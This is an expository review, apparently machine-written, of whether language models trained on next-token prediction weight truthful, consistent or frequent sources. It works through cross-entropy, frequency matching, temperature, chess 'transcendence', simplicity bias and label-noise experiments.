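# Do language models favour consistent and truthful sources? Implicit source weighting in next-token prediction

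## How next-token training treats conflicting sources

A large language model writes by predicting text. It is trained on an enormous collection of human writing, most of it from the web, and the writers disagree. Public health agencies report that COVID vaccines are safe, while conspiracy sites claim that the shots contain DNA contaminants that can trigger cancer. Nothing in the text marks which page is right. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to ask how a model comes to give one answer rather than the other. On what the paper calls the classic view, the model is most likely to produce the statement that occurs most often in its training data, whether or not it is true.

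Under implicit source weighting, by contrast, a source has more or less influence on what a model learns than its share of the text would suggest, although nobody set the weight. For example, a model would be weighting encyclopaedias if they made up a twentieth of its training text but determined its answers to half of the disputed questions. Researchers disagree about whether this happens and why. Some think frequency explains nearly everything. Others expect models to favour content that compresses well, text from recognisably truthful kinds of author, or any internally consistent account, true or not. Judging between these views requires knowing how training handles contradictions.

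### The loss and where it is lowest

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Next-token prediction means training the model to assign high probability to the token that actually comes next in the text.

The score for this is the cross-entropy loss. At each position, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed, take its natural logarithm and reverse the sign. A probability of 0.99 costs 0.01, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. The unit is the nat, and the loss on a passage is the sum over its tokens:

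$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and the bar stands for "given" the context $x$ and the tokens so far.

A model's probabilities depend on its parameters, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts them by gradient descent. For a small batch of text, the training program works out whether raising each parameter slightly would raise or lower the loss, then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times.

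Now suppose that 100 pages contain the same sentence up to the answer, that 70 of them go on with answer A and 30 with answer B, and that nothing tells the two groups of pages apart. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to A. Its average loss is

$$-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.7$, where it comes to 0.611 nats. A model that puts 0.9 on A pays 0.765. It saves about 0.25 nats on each of the 70 pages that have A, but pays about 1.10 more on each of the 30 that have B. Total confidence in A would make the loss infinite. Gradient descent arrives at the same balance from the other side. If the model has one adjustable score for A, each A page pushes that score up in proportion to $1-q$ and each B page pushes it down in proportion to $q$. The pushes cancel when $70(1-q) = 30q$, so again at 0.7.

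The same holds for any number of answers. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains that the cross-entropy loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and the model, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. In the example, the constant is 0.611, which comes from the disagreement among the pages, and the overconfident model adds 0.154 of mismatch. A model that minimises the loss does frequency matching, which means it gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency in the training text. Which answer is true doesn't affect the calculation, so every number would be the same if the 30 pages were right and the 70 wrong.

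The loss counts strings of tokens, though, and the same answer can be worded in many ways. Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Tokens* that training treats "mother" as an error where the page had "mom". Suppose the 70 A pages phrase their answer in seven ways, ten pages each, while all 30 B pages repeat one slogan. A model that matches these frequencies still gives A a total probability of 0.7, but B's slogan is the most likely single string, so a program that always prints the most likely string will print the slogan every time. A bias in the output therefore need not reflect a bias in what the model learned.

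The model with the lowest possible loss would match the training distribution exactly, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that reaching it would take a prohibitive amount of data. There is indirect evidence that real models get part of the way. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) drew 50 answers per question from models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, grouped the answers by meaning and compared the share of the most common answer with how often that answer was correct. Across more than 650 such evaluations, base models (models that have had only next-token training) were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly: where they gave the top answer 70% of the time, it was right about 70% of the time. The researchers propose that a model that is 70% confident on questions it gets right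 60% of the time could lower its loss by giving those answers less probability, and that training tends to find changes that simple.

This does not show that models match frequencies on disputed claims. Nakkiran and colleagues compared confidence with correct answers, not with the share of pages supporting each conflicting claim. They also averaged over many questions, so a model could pass while favouring a source on some questions and discounting it on others. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this gap with a weaker calibration test of their own. A model that gives every possible string the same probability passes it, even though it has learned nothing about language.

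### Where a preference can enter

The pages in the example were indistinguishable, which is rarely true of real text. Suppose that 50 of the 100 pages read like an encyclopaedia and 48 of those give A, while the other 50 read like a forum and only 22 of those give A. The totals are still 70 and 30, but the model now minimises its loss by giving A a probability of 0.96 after encyclopaedic prose and 0.44 after forum prose. This lowers the loss from 0.611 to 0.427 nats. If the question is asked in the style of an encyclopaedia, the model gives A a probability far above its overall share of 0.70, because it exactly matches the frequency of A given the context. The best prediction therefore depends on what the context reveals about the author. The idea that models group authors into truthful and untruthful personas builds on this.

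A preference can also come from the model's limits. Kalai and colleagues describe an old type of model that predicts each word from only the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both end in "out of", so the model must go wrong at least half the time, even though telling the sentences apart would lower its loss. Modern networks use much more context, but their data still limits them. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occur exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even when every birthday in the text is correct. Networks also tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones (simplicity bias), so a network that stops training early may be good at predicting answers that follow a rule but still poor at predicting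 answers that follow none.

A network uses the same parameters to answer many different questions, so a training step that lowers the loss on one page also shifts its predictions about other things. Repeating a claim is different from relying on it. A model internalises a statement if it treats the statement as true when answering later questions that depend on it. In an example from *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024), a model has internalised "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" to the extent that it suggests travelling to Rome rather than Paris when someone asks how to get to the tower. In the paper's main experiment, a 2.8-billion-parameter model received further training on statements from two artificial sources, one that had proved reliable earlier in training and one that had not. The training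 losses on the two sets of new statements were essentially identical, but the model internalised the reliable source's statements more, so how well a model predicts a statement does not by itself determine how much that statement affects its other answers.

Some biases are built into the training objective, while others come from the learner. The objective is the loss averaged over a particular body of text, and it determines the probabilities that a perfect learner would give in each context the text covers. Sensitivity to the speaker is built in, since a model that ignores informative cues cannot reach the minimum loss. But this is sensitivity to the source, not to which source is right, because the optimal probabilities would be the same if the forum were right and the encyclopaedia wrong. A preference for A over B in the same context, beyond A's share there, raises the loss. If a trained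 model has such a preference, it comes from the learner, through its size, its architecture, the order in which gradient descent found the patterns or the moment when training stopped. The objective also doesn't determine the answers to questions unlike anything in the text, so even a model with the lowest possible loss answers them in a way that depends on the learner.

The two kinds of learner effect should respond differently to more training on the same pages. Further training should gradually remove a preference that exists only because the model has not finished learning those pages, but it may not change a preference in how the model extends them to new questions.

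### Content bias

People also learn from sources that contradict one another, and anthropologists had terms for this problem long before language models. Henrich and McElreath, in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution* (2003), divide the tendencies that guide such learning into content biases and context biases. A content bias, which Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson had earlier called a direct bias, works through cues in the idea or behaviour itself. People prefer steel axes to stone ones because steel fells a tree with much less work, whoever owns the axe. A context bias works through the success, prestige or number of the people who hold the idea. To illustrate copying the majority, Henrich and McElreath describe a hunter choosing between blowgun and bow, whose own experience would lead him to the better weapon 60% of the time. If he looks at ten other hunters and does what most of them do,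 his chances rise to 75%.

In these terms, a frequency matcher has no bias, because it gives each answer as often as that answer appears in its training data. A model that gave A a probability of 0.9 in the 70/30 question merely because A was the majority answer would have a conformist bias, and the loss would penalise it. A model that gives A more weight in encyclopaedic prose has a context bias, because it is responding to the source. A content bias would be a tendency to favour an answer because of what it says, with the type and number of sources held equal.

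Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appear once with a correct derivation and once with an error, in the same format, so that neither frequency nor style favours either answer. Many studies report pair accuracy, which is how often a model gives the correct answer a higher probability than one chosen wrong answer. Pair accuracy can be high even when the model has no preference for correct answers. Suppose the errors can take ten forms and the model has learned only that half of all answers are wrong. It gives 0.5 to the correct answer and 0.05 to each of the ten wrong ones, so its pair accuracy is 100%. Krestnikov instead divides the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of the correct answer and all the wrong answers the error generator could have produced.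 On this measure, called the correct share, a model that only matches frequencies scores exactly 0.5, however many forms the error takes. A share reliably above 0.5, with length and wording controlled, would count as a content bias.

A network that learned regular answers more readily than irregular ones would not necessarily be biased towards truth. It would favour correct arithmetic over random slips, but for the same reason it might favour a tidy false system over a messy true one. Henrich and McElreath mention something like this bias in humans, who may take up an idea because it "fits together" with one they already hold. They warn that human content biases can be accidental by-products of how minds work, and that some now favour quite harmful practices.

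### Why chatbots cannot settle the question

A current chatbot asked about vaccines and cancer will most likely side with the health agencies. This is poor evidence about next-token prediction, because developers have intervened twice.

Developers first intervene in the text before training, usually by removing duplicates, spam and pages that a filter rates as low quality. Suppose 70 pages give answer A and 30 give answer B. If the filter removes 25 of the B pages, A's share rises from 70% to 93%, and a model that only matches frequencies will give A a probability of 0.93. Its output will look just like that of a model that gives A extra weight. But this is not implicit source weighting, because someone set the weight by filtering the pages.

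After next-token training, developers also adjust the model towards the answers that people, or other models standing in for people, prefer. Kalai and colleagues report that such training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, which are the cases where one would look for a preference for truth. The argument for frequency matching no longer applies, because the loss is no longer cross-entropy on found text. OpenAI histograms reprinted by Kalai and colleagues show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the base version of Mistral-7B and a version with further next-token training on example conversations were fairly well calibrated, but the version that had also been trained on preferences was markedly miscalibrated.

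Chatbots that reason at length before answering add a further complication. When Nakkiran and colleagues had base models work through school mathematics step by step, the most common final answer was almost always right, but the share of samples that gave it was much lower than its accuracy. After this reasoning, an answer's probability no longer matched how often it was correct, let alone how often anyone had written it down.

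Base models give cleaner evidence, especially those whose training text is public. So do models that researchers train from scratch on text they wrote themselves, because they chose the share of each answer. But these from-scratch experiments are small. Most of the models in Krestnikov's main experiments have fewer than 100 million parameters and are trained only on a few thousand mathematical problems.

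## The view that models learn what is said most often

The frequency view holds that a model's answer depends almost entirely on how often each possible answer occurs in the training text. On this view, a model can name the capital of France because many pages mention it, cannot name an obscure poet's birthplace because few pages mention it, and repeats a popular myth because people often repeat it. The view needs no mechanism beyond the training loss, which is lowest when the model's predictions match the frequencies in the text. Anyone who proposes a further preference has to show that frequency does not fully explain the model's answers.

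### Facts that appear in many documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, compared models' answers to thousands of trivia questions with the number of relevant training documents for each question. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the relevant documents were those that mention both Dante and Florence. They counted these documents by searching 2.1 terabytes of text with software that recognises names. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

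When people answered the same kind of question with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, they did best on the rare facts. This rules out confusing questions as the reason models do worse on rare facts, but it is little evidence of how hard the facts are to remember. Kandpal and colleagues therefore also trained two 4.8-billion-parameter models, one on a large web collection and one on the same collection without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Those documents made up about 30% of the collection. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, while both did badly on questions that originally had few. The second model was also trained for 30% fewer steps, which may explain a little of the gap.

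The counts are rough. When the researchers read one counted document for each of 300 questions, only 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% had some relevant information. A bigger problem for the present question is that the method counts only documents that mention the correct answer. If a fact appears in 10,000 documents, there may be no documents that give a different answer, or there may be 9,000. The experiment shows that a fact has to appear many times in the training data before a model can reliably reproduce it, which is also compatible with the view that models favour compressible or truthful text.

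Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, came closer to testing rival answers. They studied 32 masked language models, an older type that fills in a missing word instead of predicting the next one. Such a model might complete "Barack Obama was born in ..." with Chicago, regardless of the words "was born in", because Chicago is the place that most often shares a sentence with Obama in the training text.

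Retraining 32 models on altered text was impractical, so the researchers estimated the effect statistically. For each subject, they compared the word that appears with it most often in the text with the second most frequent, adjusting for how often each pair occurs. They also wrote sentences about a different fact for the same subject, such as "Safari was sold to ..." in place of "Safari is a product of ...". A model that relies only on which words appear together would answer "Apple" both times. Appearing most often with the subject made a word 18.5 percentage points more likely to be the answer of a model called BERT-base. The effect was nearly the same, 17.8 points on average, across 25 versions trained from different random starting points, but only 5.8 points in a version of RoBERTa, another model. The effect also varied with the type of fact, from almost nothing for a person's occupation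 to 57.7 points for a product's manufacturer.

This is unlikely to be a side effect of true answers being common, because a model that was always correct would have scored 0.2 on the same measure. The estimate does assume that the researchers measured everything that influences both the counts and the answers, which Elazar and colleagues call untestable. The effect is also cruder than frequency matching. A model that matched frequencies would give each place the probability it has after "Barack Obama was born in", however often Chicago appeared in other text about Obama. These models gave weight to those other mentions too.

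### Whether the relation holds in larger models

Larger models need fewer documents to learn a fact, but frequency still matters. For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of BLOOM's size. If that trend continued, matching human accuracy would take a quadrillion parameters according to the paper's introduction, or over a quintillion according to its detailed analysis. Collecting more text looked unpromising too, since facts that are rare in one web collection tend to be rare in the others.

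*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on more than 8,900 scholarly references, using an automated system to check whether the references were right. Recall followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against a weighted sum of the logarithms of model size and of the topic's presence in the training data. These two quantities explained 60% of the variation across 16 models from four families, and between 74% and 94% within a single family. The researchers suggest that a fact is like a signal that has to rise above noise. Frequent topics give a stronger signal, and the noise level depends on the model's capacity. Other influences may explain some of the remaining 40%, though part of it evidently comes from differences between model families.

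*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) separates how often a person or thing appears in the training data under any name from how often it appears under the name used in the question. In Pythia-12B, an open model with public training data, higher values of both counts were associated with higher accuracy. When the question used the main name, the count over all names predicted accuracy better. This suggests that mentions under one name help a model answer questions that use another, so accuracy does not depend only on how often a particular string of words appears.

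Common facts can also crowd out rare ones. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a "Law of Knowledge Overshadowing", according to which popular knowledge suppresses less popular knowledge, and false answers become more common as the competing knowledge becomes more popular. If so, frequent content has more influence than its share in a given context warrants. That would be a kind of implicit source weighting, but it would favour popularity over truth.

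*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) reports that the most advanced models now agree so often on common factual questions that such questions hardly tell them apart. It instead uses rare facts on which several documents give different, verified accounts, and measures how many of these accounts a model can recover without seeing the documents. This is a better test of the frequency view than ordinary trivia, because a model that matched frequencies would keep all the accounts in proportion rather than settle on one.

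### TruthfulQA and popular mistakes

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that each have a famous wrong answer, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 answered only "You smash a mirror," while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The researchers call the largest model's answer an imitative falsehood, a false answer that is likely in the training text.

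The best model, the largest GPT-3 with instructions that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models were also generally less truthful than smaller ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. In GPT-Neo/J, a family of open models, the largest was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. On the frequency view, this happens because a larger model predicts its training text better, so it makes fewer random mistakes and reproduces more of the mistakes that people make.

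Question selection and confusing wording are other possible explanations. GPT-3's low score was partly due to selection, because Lin and colleagues had tried out many of the questions on it and discarded those it consistently got right. However, GPT-Neo/J was not used in the selection and showed the same decline. Confusing wording also seems unlikely to explain the decline, because larger models did better when the researchers changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, and paraphrasing the original questions made little difference.

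The scoring also favoured small models, because it counted "No comment" as truthful. Only 21% of the best model's answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 87% of the person's, and changing the instructions had little effect on the model's figure. But evasive answers cannot fully explain why larger models did worse, because they also did worse in a multiple-choice version that scored models by the probability they gave to the true answers. No model did significantly better than guessing in that version. The evidence for imitation is still indirect, since none of these tests compares the number of training pages that contain each answer.

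Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, list TruthfulQA among earlier tasks on which scores fell and then rose again as models grew. They tested eleven other tasks on which larger models had done worse. On six of them, scores for Google's PaLM fell and then rose as the model grew to 540 billion parameters. On one of the six, which asks for a famous quotation with a different ending, PaLM's accuracy was 55% at 1 billion parameters, 31% at 62 billion and 40% at 540 billion.

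Wei and colleagues suggest that such tasks contain a distraction. In their account, a medium-sized model has learned the quotation but cannot yet ignore it when told to, while a larger model can. They did not test this idea, and even the largest PaLM did worse on the quotations than the smallest. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) also describes a reversal in the opposite direction. On a task that required resisting instructions inserted into a prompt, models first improved with size and then got worse.

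A recovery on TruthfulQA counts against treating the earlier decline as proof of frequency matching, because if models matched frequency, the largest should reproduce human errors most closely. The recovery can still be consistent with the view, since a larger model may also use context better. The standard TruthfulQA prompt contains trivia questions, and correct answers are probably more common in text that looks like a quiz than on the web at large. But if any improvement can be attributed to context, the scores no longer test the view unless someone also counts the answers in comparable contexts.

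Current TruthfulQA scores are even less useful. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports signs that the benchmark has contaminated training data, so models may have seen the questions and answers before the test. Filtering out exact copies does not solve this, because paraphrased or translated questions get past standard filters. A model with only 13 billion parameters, trained on such questions, has matched GPT-4 on leaked benchmarks. Developers also train chatbots to avoid common misconceptions. A high score in 2026 could reflect contamination or this training, so the benchmark's results on older base models are the most useful for this question.

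### How counting can produce truth

Models that only match frequencies could still be right about many things on which the web is often wrong. One reason is that correct answers tend to agree, while wrong answers vary. Suppose that 40 of 100 pages give the correct answer and the other 60 are split evenly among 12 wrong answers. A model that matches these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.40 and each wrong answer 0.05. If the program that runs the model always picks the most likely answer, it is right every time, but if it picks answers at random according to their probabilities, it is right 40% of the time.

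Most programs allow something in between, through a setting called temperature. Dividing the model's scores by a temperature $T$ has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling so that they add up to 1:

$$p_T(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/T}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/T}}$$

Lower temperatures raise the probability of whichever answer was already most likely. If all 60 wrong pages state the same falsehood, that answer is the falsehood. The table gives the probability of printing the correct answer in the two cases.

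| Temperature | 12 different wrong answers | One shared wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| 0.25 | 0.997 | 0.16 |
| 0 (always the likeliest) | 1 | 0 |

The model's probabilities are the same in every row, so the apparent preference for truth in the first column comes entirely from how the program picks an answer. With 12 equally common errors, the correct answer leads as soon as more than one page in 13 gives it. It leads whenever it is more common than the most common single error, even if most pages are wrong. If 41 of the wrong pages gave the same answer, that answer would lead the correct one, which 40 pages give, even if the other 19 all differed.

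This also affects how to interpret the trivia and TruthfulQA results, because Kandpal and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both had the model output the most likely next token at each step in their main tests. With this method, a modest change in the number of pages can switch the output from wrong to right if it makes the correct answer more likely than its strongest rival. Taking the most likely answer does the most harm on questions where many people share the same mistake, and TruthfulQA collects such questions.

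### Models that outplay their teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned this arithmetic into a theory and tried it on chess. They ask when a model trained to imitate several experts can outperform the best of them. In the theory, all the experts answer the same range of questions, and a perfectly trained model gives each answer the average of the probabilities that the experts give it:

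$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ an answer and $k$ the number of experts. If the model samples from this average, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which cannot exceed the best expert's score. The only way to do better in this setting is to lower the sampling temperature.

Suppose three experts each know a different third of a subject and guess among ten possible answers on the rest. Each is right 40% of the time, because they know the answer to a third of the questions and guess correctly on a tenth of the others. On any question, one expert knows the answer and two are guessing, so averaging their answer probabilities gives 0.40 to the correct answer and about 0.07 to each of the nine wrong ones. Sampling from this average is no more accurate than asking one expert, but its most likely answer is always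 correct. The proof also covers a single expert who knows everything but sometimes answers at random.

Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on games from the chess site Lichess. Each model saw only games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models received the moves and result of each game, but not the players' ratings or the rules of chess. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three levels.

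At a temperature of 0.001, where models almost always pick the most likely move, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 reached a rating of around 1500. The model capped at 1500 did not rise above its cap. For the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often move sensibly until they blunder, and that they blunder in different ways.

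The researchers think the third model failed because the players it learned from were too alike. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player doesn't play like a 2000 player who makes random mistakes, because 1500 players share their remaining weaknesses. Moves varied less in the data with the higher rating cap, which is consistent with this explanation. But the researchers could measure variety only in positions that came up often, which excludes most of the middle of the game, and three models are too few to rule out other explanations. Zhang and colleagues also caution that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts can't.

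Chess differs from a public dispute because two players who blunder in the same position have usually not copied each other, while websites often copy falsehoods. The theory also assumes that the question gives no clue to which expert is answering. Zhang and colleagues note that without this assumption, a model might beat its teachers by giving some of them more weight, even when it samples at the normal temperature. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats removing errors as one of three ways a model can surpass its sources, along with selecting among skills and generalising beyond them.

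### What the view rules out

Most of this evidence supports the weaker claim that models learn common things better than rare ones. The stronger claim is that every page counts equally. Under this claim, if 50 pages give one answer and 50 give another in the same kind of context, a model should assign each answer a probability of 0.5, whether the answers are true or false, regular or irregular. Krestnikov's equal-frequency experiments test this claim directly.

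Under the strict view, an author's reputation also has no effect when the context doesn't reveal the source. Suppose two authors disagree about a new fact, each in 50 pages, and only one of them is reliable on every other subject. If a question neither names an author nor hints at one through its style, the model should split its probability evenly between the two answers. Replacing ten of one author's pages with ten of the other's should shift exactly 0.10 of the probability towards the answer that gained pages, whichever author gave it.

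## The view that truth is easier to learn because it compresses

When correct and wrong answers are equally common, frequency matching predicts that a model will split its probability evenly between them. The compression view predicts that the model will favour the correct answer if the wrong answers have nothing in common. A single rule covers every multiplication problem in the training text, but unrelated errors have to be memorised one at a time. A learner that picks up short rules more easily than long lists would learn the correct answers first, and might still favour them when training ends.

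This view holds only if networks favour simple patterns and the truth is simpler than the alternatives. There is good evidence for the first condition, although most of it comes from image classifiers. Whether the truth is simpler depends on the subject.

### Why networks learn shared patterns first

Gradient descent adds up the parameter changes that would lower the loss on each training example. Chatterjee (2020) argues in *Coherent Gradients* that this addition explains why networks find shared patterns early. Each example's change can be drawn as an arrow of length 1. If 100 arrows point the same way, their sum has length 100. If they are all at right angles to one another, Pythagoras's theorem gives a length of only 10, the square root of 100. Random directions give about the same result, because two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost always close to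 perpendicular.

In symbols, with $g_i$ for the arrow that belongs to example $i$:

$$\Big\lVert \sum_i g_i \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_i \lVert g_i \rVert^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} g_i \cdot g_j$$

The double bars stand for length. The product $g_i \cdot g_j$ is zero for perpendicular arrows and positive for arrows that point in similar directions. For 100 unrelated examples, only the first sum remains, and the total is 100. For 100 identical examples, the second sum adds 9,900, bringing the total to 10,000. The drop in loss from one small step is roughly proportional to this total, so the loss falls about 100 times as fast when the examples are identical as when they are unrelated.

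*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. A model multiplies six inputs by six adjustable weights and adds the results. Each of the four training examples has a private input, useful only for that example, and all four share a sixth input that always predicts the answer. The weights start at zero, and gradient descent increases the shared weight four times as fast as each private weight, so training ends with the shared weight at 0.8 and each private weight at 0.2. For a fifth, unseen example whose correct answer is −1, the model predicts −0.8. If the shared input carries no information, the model still fits all four training examples perfectly but predicts 0 for the fifth.

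Chatterjee and Zielinski also estimated how many examples, counting itself, each example helps during a training step. The figure peaked at about 40 for a sample of 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, but was only one or two when random noise replaced the photographs. In a different network, AlexNet, random images also reached about 40, although real ones reached more than twice that. They attribute this to their measure, which averages over the whole network and which they call "a blunt instrument", because the random images still pulled in unrelated directions in AlexNet's first layer. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result.

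This arithmetic does not depend on truth. A hundred pages that apply the same false rule also add up to a push of 100. The mechanism helps correct answers only where they have more in common with each other than the wrong answers do.

### Networks trained on wrong labels

The classic tests of this idea date from 2017 to 2020 and mostly use small networks that sort pictures into ten categories. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels in two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Accuracy on new, correctly labelled pictures peaked before the networks had fitted their training labels, then fell as the networks memorised the wrong labels.

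The same researchers also trained a network from 100 random starting points, with a single pass through the data each time. The network consistently got some real pictures right and others wrong, so some were easier than others. Pictures made of random noise differed in difficulty no more than chance would produce. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, slowed the memorising of random labels but did little harm to accuracy on real data.

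In his own experiment, Chatterjee shuffled a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the MNIST labels and measured how much the correctly labelled and mislabelled digits each contributed to the fall in loss. With a quarter or half of the labels shuffled, the correctly labelled digits contributed more at first. The network fitted them within a few steps, and the mislabelled digits then accounted for most of the remaining fall in loss. By the end of training, the network reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones.

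Models therefore learn regular examples earlier, but enough training on the same data removes this advantage. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, finds sufficient evidence that pattern learning dominates early training and memorisation dominates later. Large language models usually train on most of their text only once or a few times, so the early phase is more relevant to them than to these image classifiers.

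Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept all the correct labels and added random ones. In the hardest MNIST test, each image of a digit appeared once with its correct label and about 100 more times with random labels. One random label in ten is correct by chance, so about 11 of every 101 labels were correct and each wrong digit got about 10. The best network labelled 91% of new images correctly. With 10 random labels for each correct one, a network reached more than 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with 5 random labels for each correct one, the correct label was among the network's top five guesses more than 70% of the time.

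Frequency matching also predicts this result, so it need not reflect a preference for truth. A perfect frequency matcher would give the correct digit a probability of 0.109 and each wrong digit 0.099, and the MNIST test counted only the top answer, so this small lead would be enough. Frequency matching doesn't explain how a network detects such a small margin. For a single picture, the correct label leads by one on average, while the number of times any label turns up by chance typically varies by about three. A program that memorised labels picture by picture would usually choose a wrong one. The network could only succeed by pooling thousands of digits that look alike, so that the random errors largely cancelled and the extra correct labels added up. To pool enough examples to reach 90% accuracy, it needed 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels per correct one, and 10,000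 when there were 50.

Theory gives the same limit. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proved that certain networks, given enough data, reach the best possible accuracy if errors are evenly spread and their share stays below $(K-1)/K$, where $K$ is the number of categories. Above that share, the correct label is no longer the most common one. For ten digits the limit is 90%, just above the roughly 89% of labels that were wrong in the hardest MNIST test.

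Using 20 noisy labels for each correct one, Rolnick and colleagues then made one wrong label more and more common, until it was as frequent as the correct label. Accuracy stayed about the same as with evenly spread errors until the two labels were nearly equally common. In these experiments, simplicity bias helped networks detect the most common label, but nothing suggests that it would have helped them learn the correct label if a wrong one had been more common.

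### What counts as simple

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, tested which patterns networks learn first by training them on imitations of the CIFAR-10 photographs. The crudest imitation kept only each category's average pixel values and how pairs of pixels vary together. For about the first 50 training steps, a network trained on it classified real photographs as well as a network trained on the real ones. With two more realistic imitations, the match lasted for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. So the network trained on real photographs initially gained nothing from their finer detail.

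*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) reversed the experiment by training on real pictures and testing on altered ones. The researchers changed the pixel values of pictures in one category to match the typical values of another, but a person could still recognise the objects. Between roughly training steps 16 and 4,096, the networks tended to classify the altered pictures as the second category, most often around step 512.

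They also extended the idea to language, proving that the equivalents of these simple statistics in text are counts of short token sequences, such as single tokens and pairs. They then tested Pythia language models on artificial text that matched real text only in its counts of single tokens or of pairs. During training, the models first got better at predicting this text, then got worse as they came to rely on longer patterns, and finally improved beyond their earlier best. The researchers attribute the late improvement to the models learning to infer a passage's statistics from the passage itself.

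This complicates the compression view, because the first simple patterns that a language model learns are word counts, which have little to do with truth. The link between Obama and Chicago that misled the older masked models is a simple pattern of this kind. Early in training, simplicity bias may therefore make a model rely more on frequency.

Other researchers define simplicity by how briefly one can describe what a network does. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. It has 128 possible inputs, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. Without training the network, they set its parameters at random up to 10 billion times and recorded which function it computed each time. Some functions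 came up repeatedly, which would almost certainly not have happened if all functions were equally likely. They estimate that the functions' probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude.

All the frequent functions were simple, in the sense that a standard compression method could greatly shorten the list of their 128 outputs. This fits a general upper limit from information theory:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde K(f) + b}$$

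Here $P(f)$ is the probability of getting function $f$ from random parameters, $\tilde K(f)$ is an estimate of the length of the shortest description of $f$, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for the network. If $a$ is 1, ten extra bits of description lower the limit on $P(f)$ by a factor of 1,024. The network also generalised badly when the researchers trained it on complicated functions.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that this bias suits real problems. No learner can do well on every conceivable problem, and nearly all conceivable data are incompressible. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits. But the problems people care about share a lot of structure, so a learner that favours simple answers does well on them. This helps explain why networks work, but it doesn't show that the simpler side of a particular dispute is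 true.

A network may also fail to learn a pattern that has a short description. In one of Krestnikov's tests, the program that wrote the training text chose its wrong answer by adding up the numbers in the problem and taking a remainder. This rule fits in one line of code, but none of the models learned it, whatever their size. Implicit source weighting would depend on which patterns a network can learn, and these only partly overlap with the patterns that compress well.

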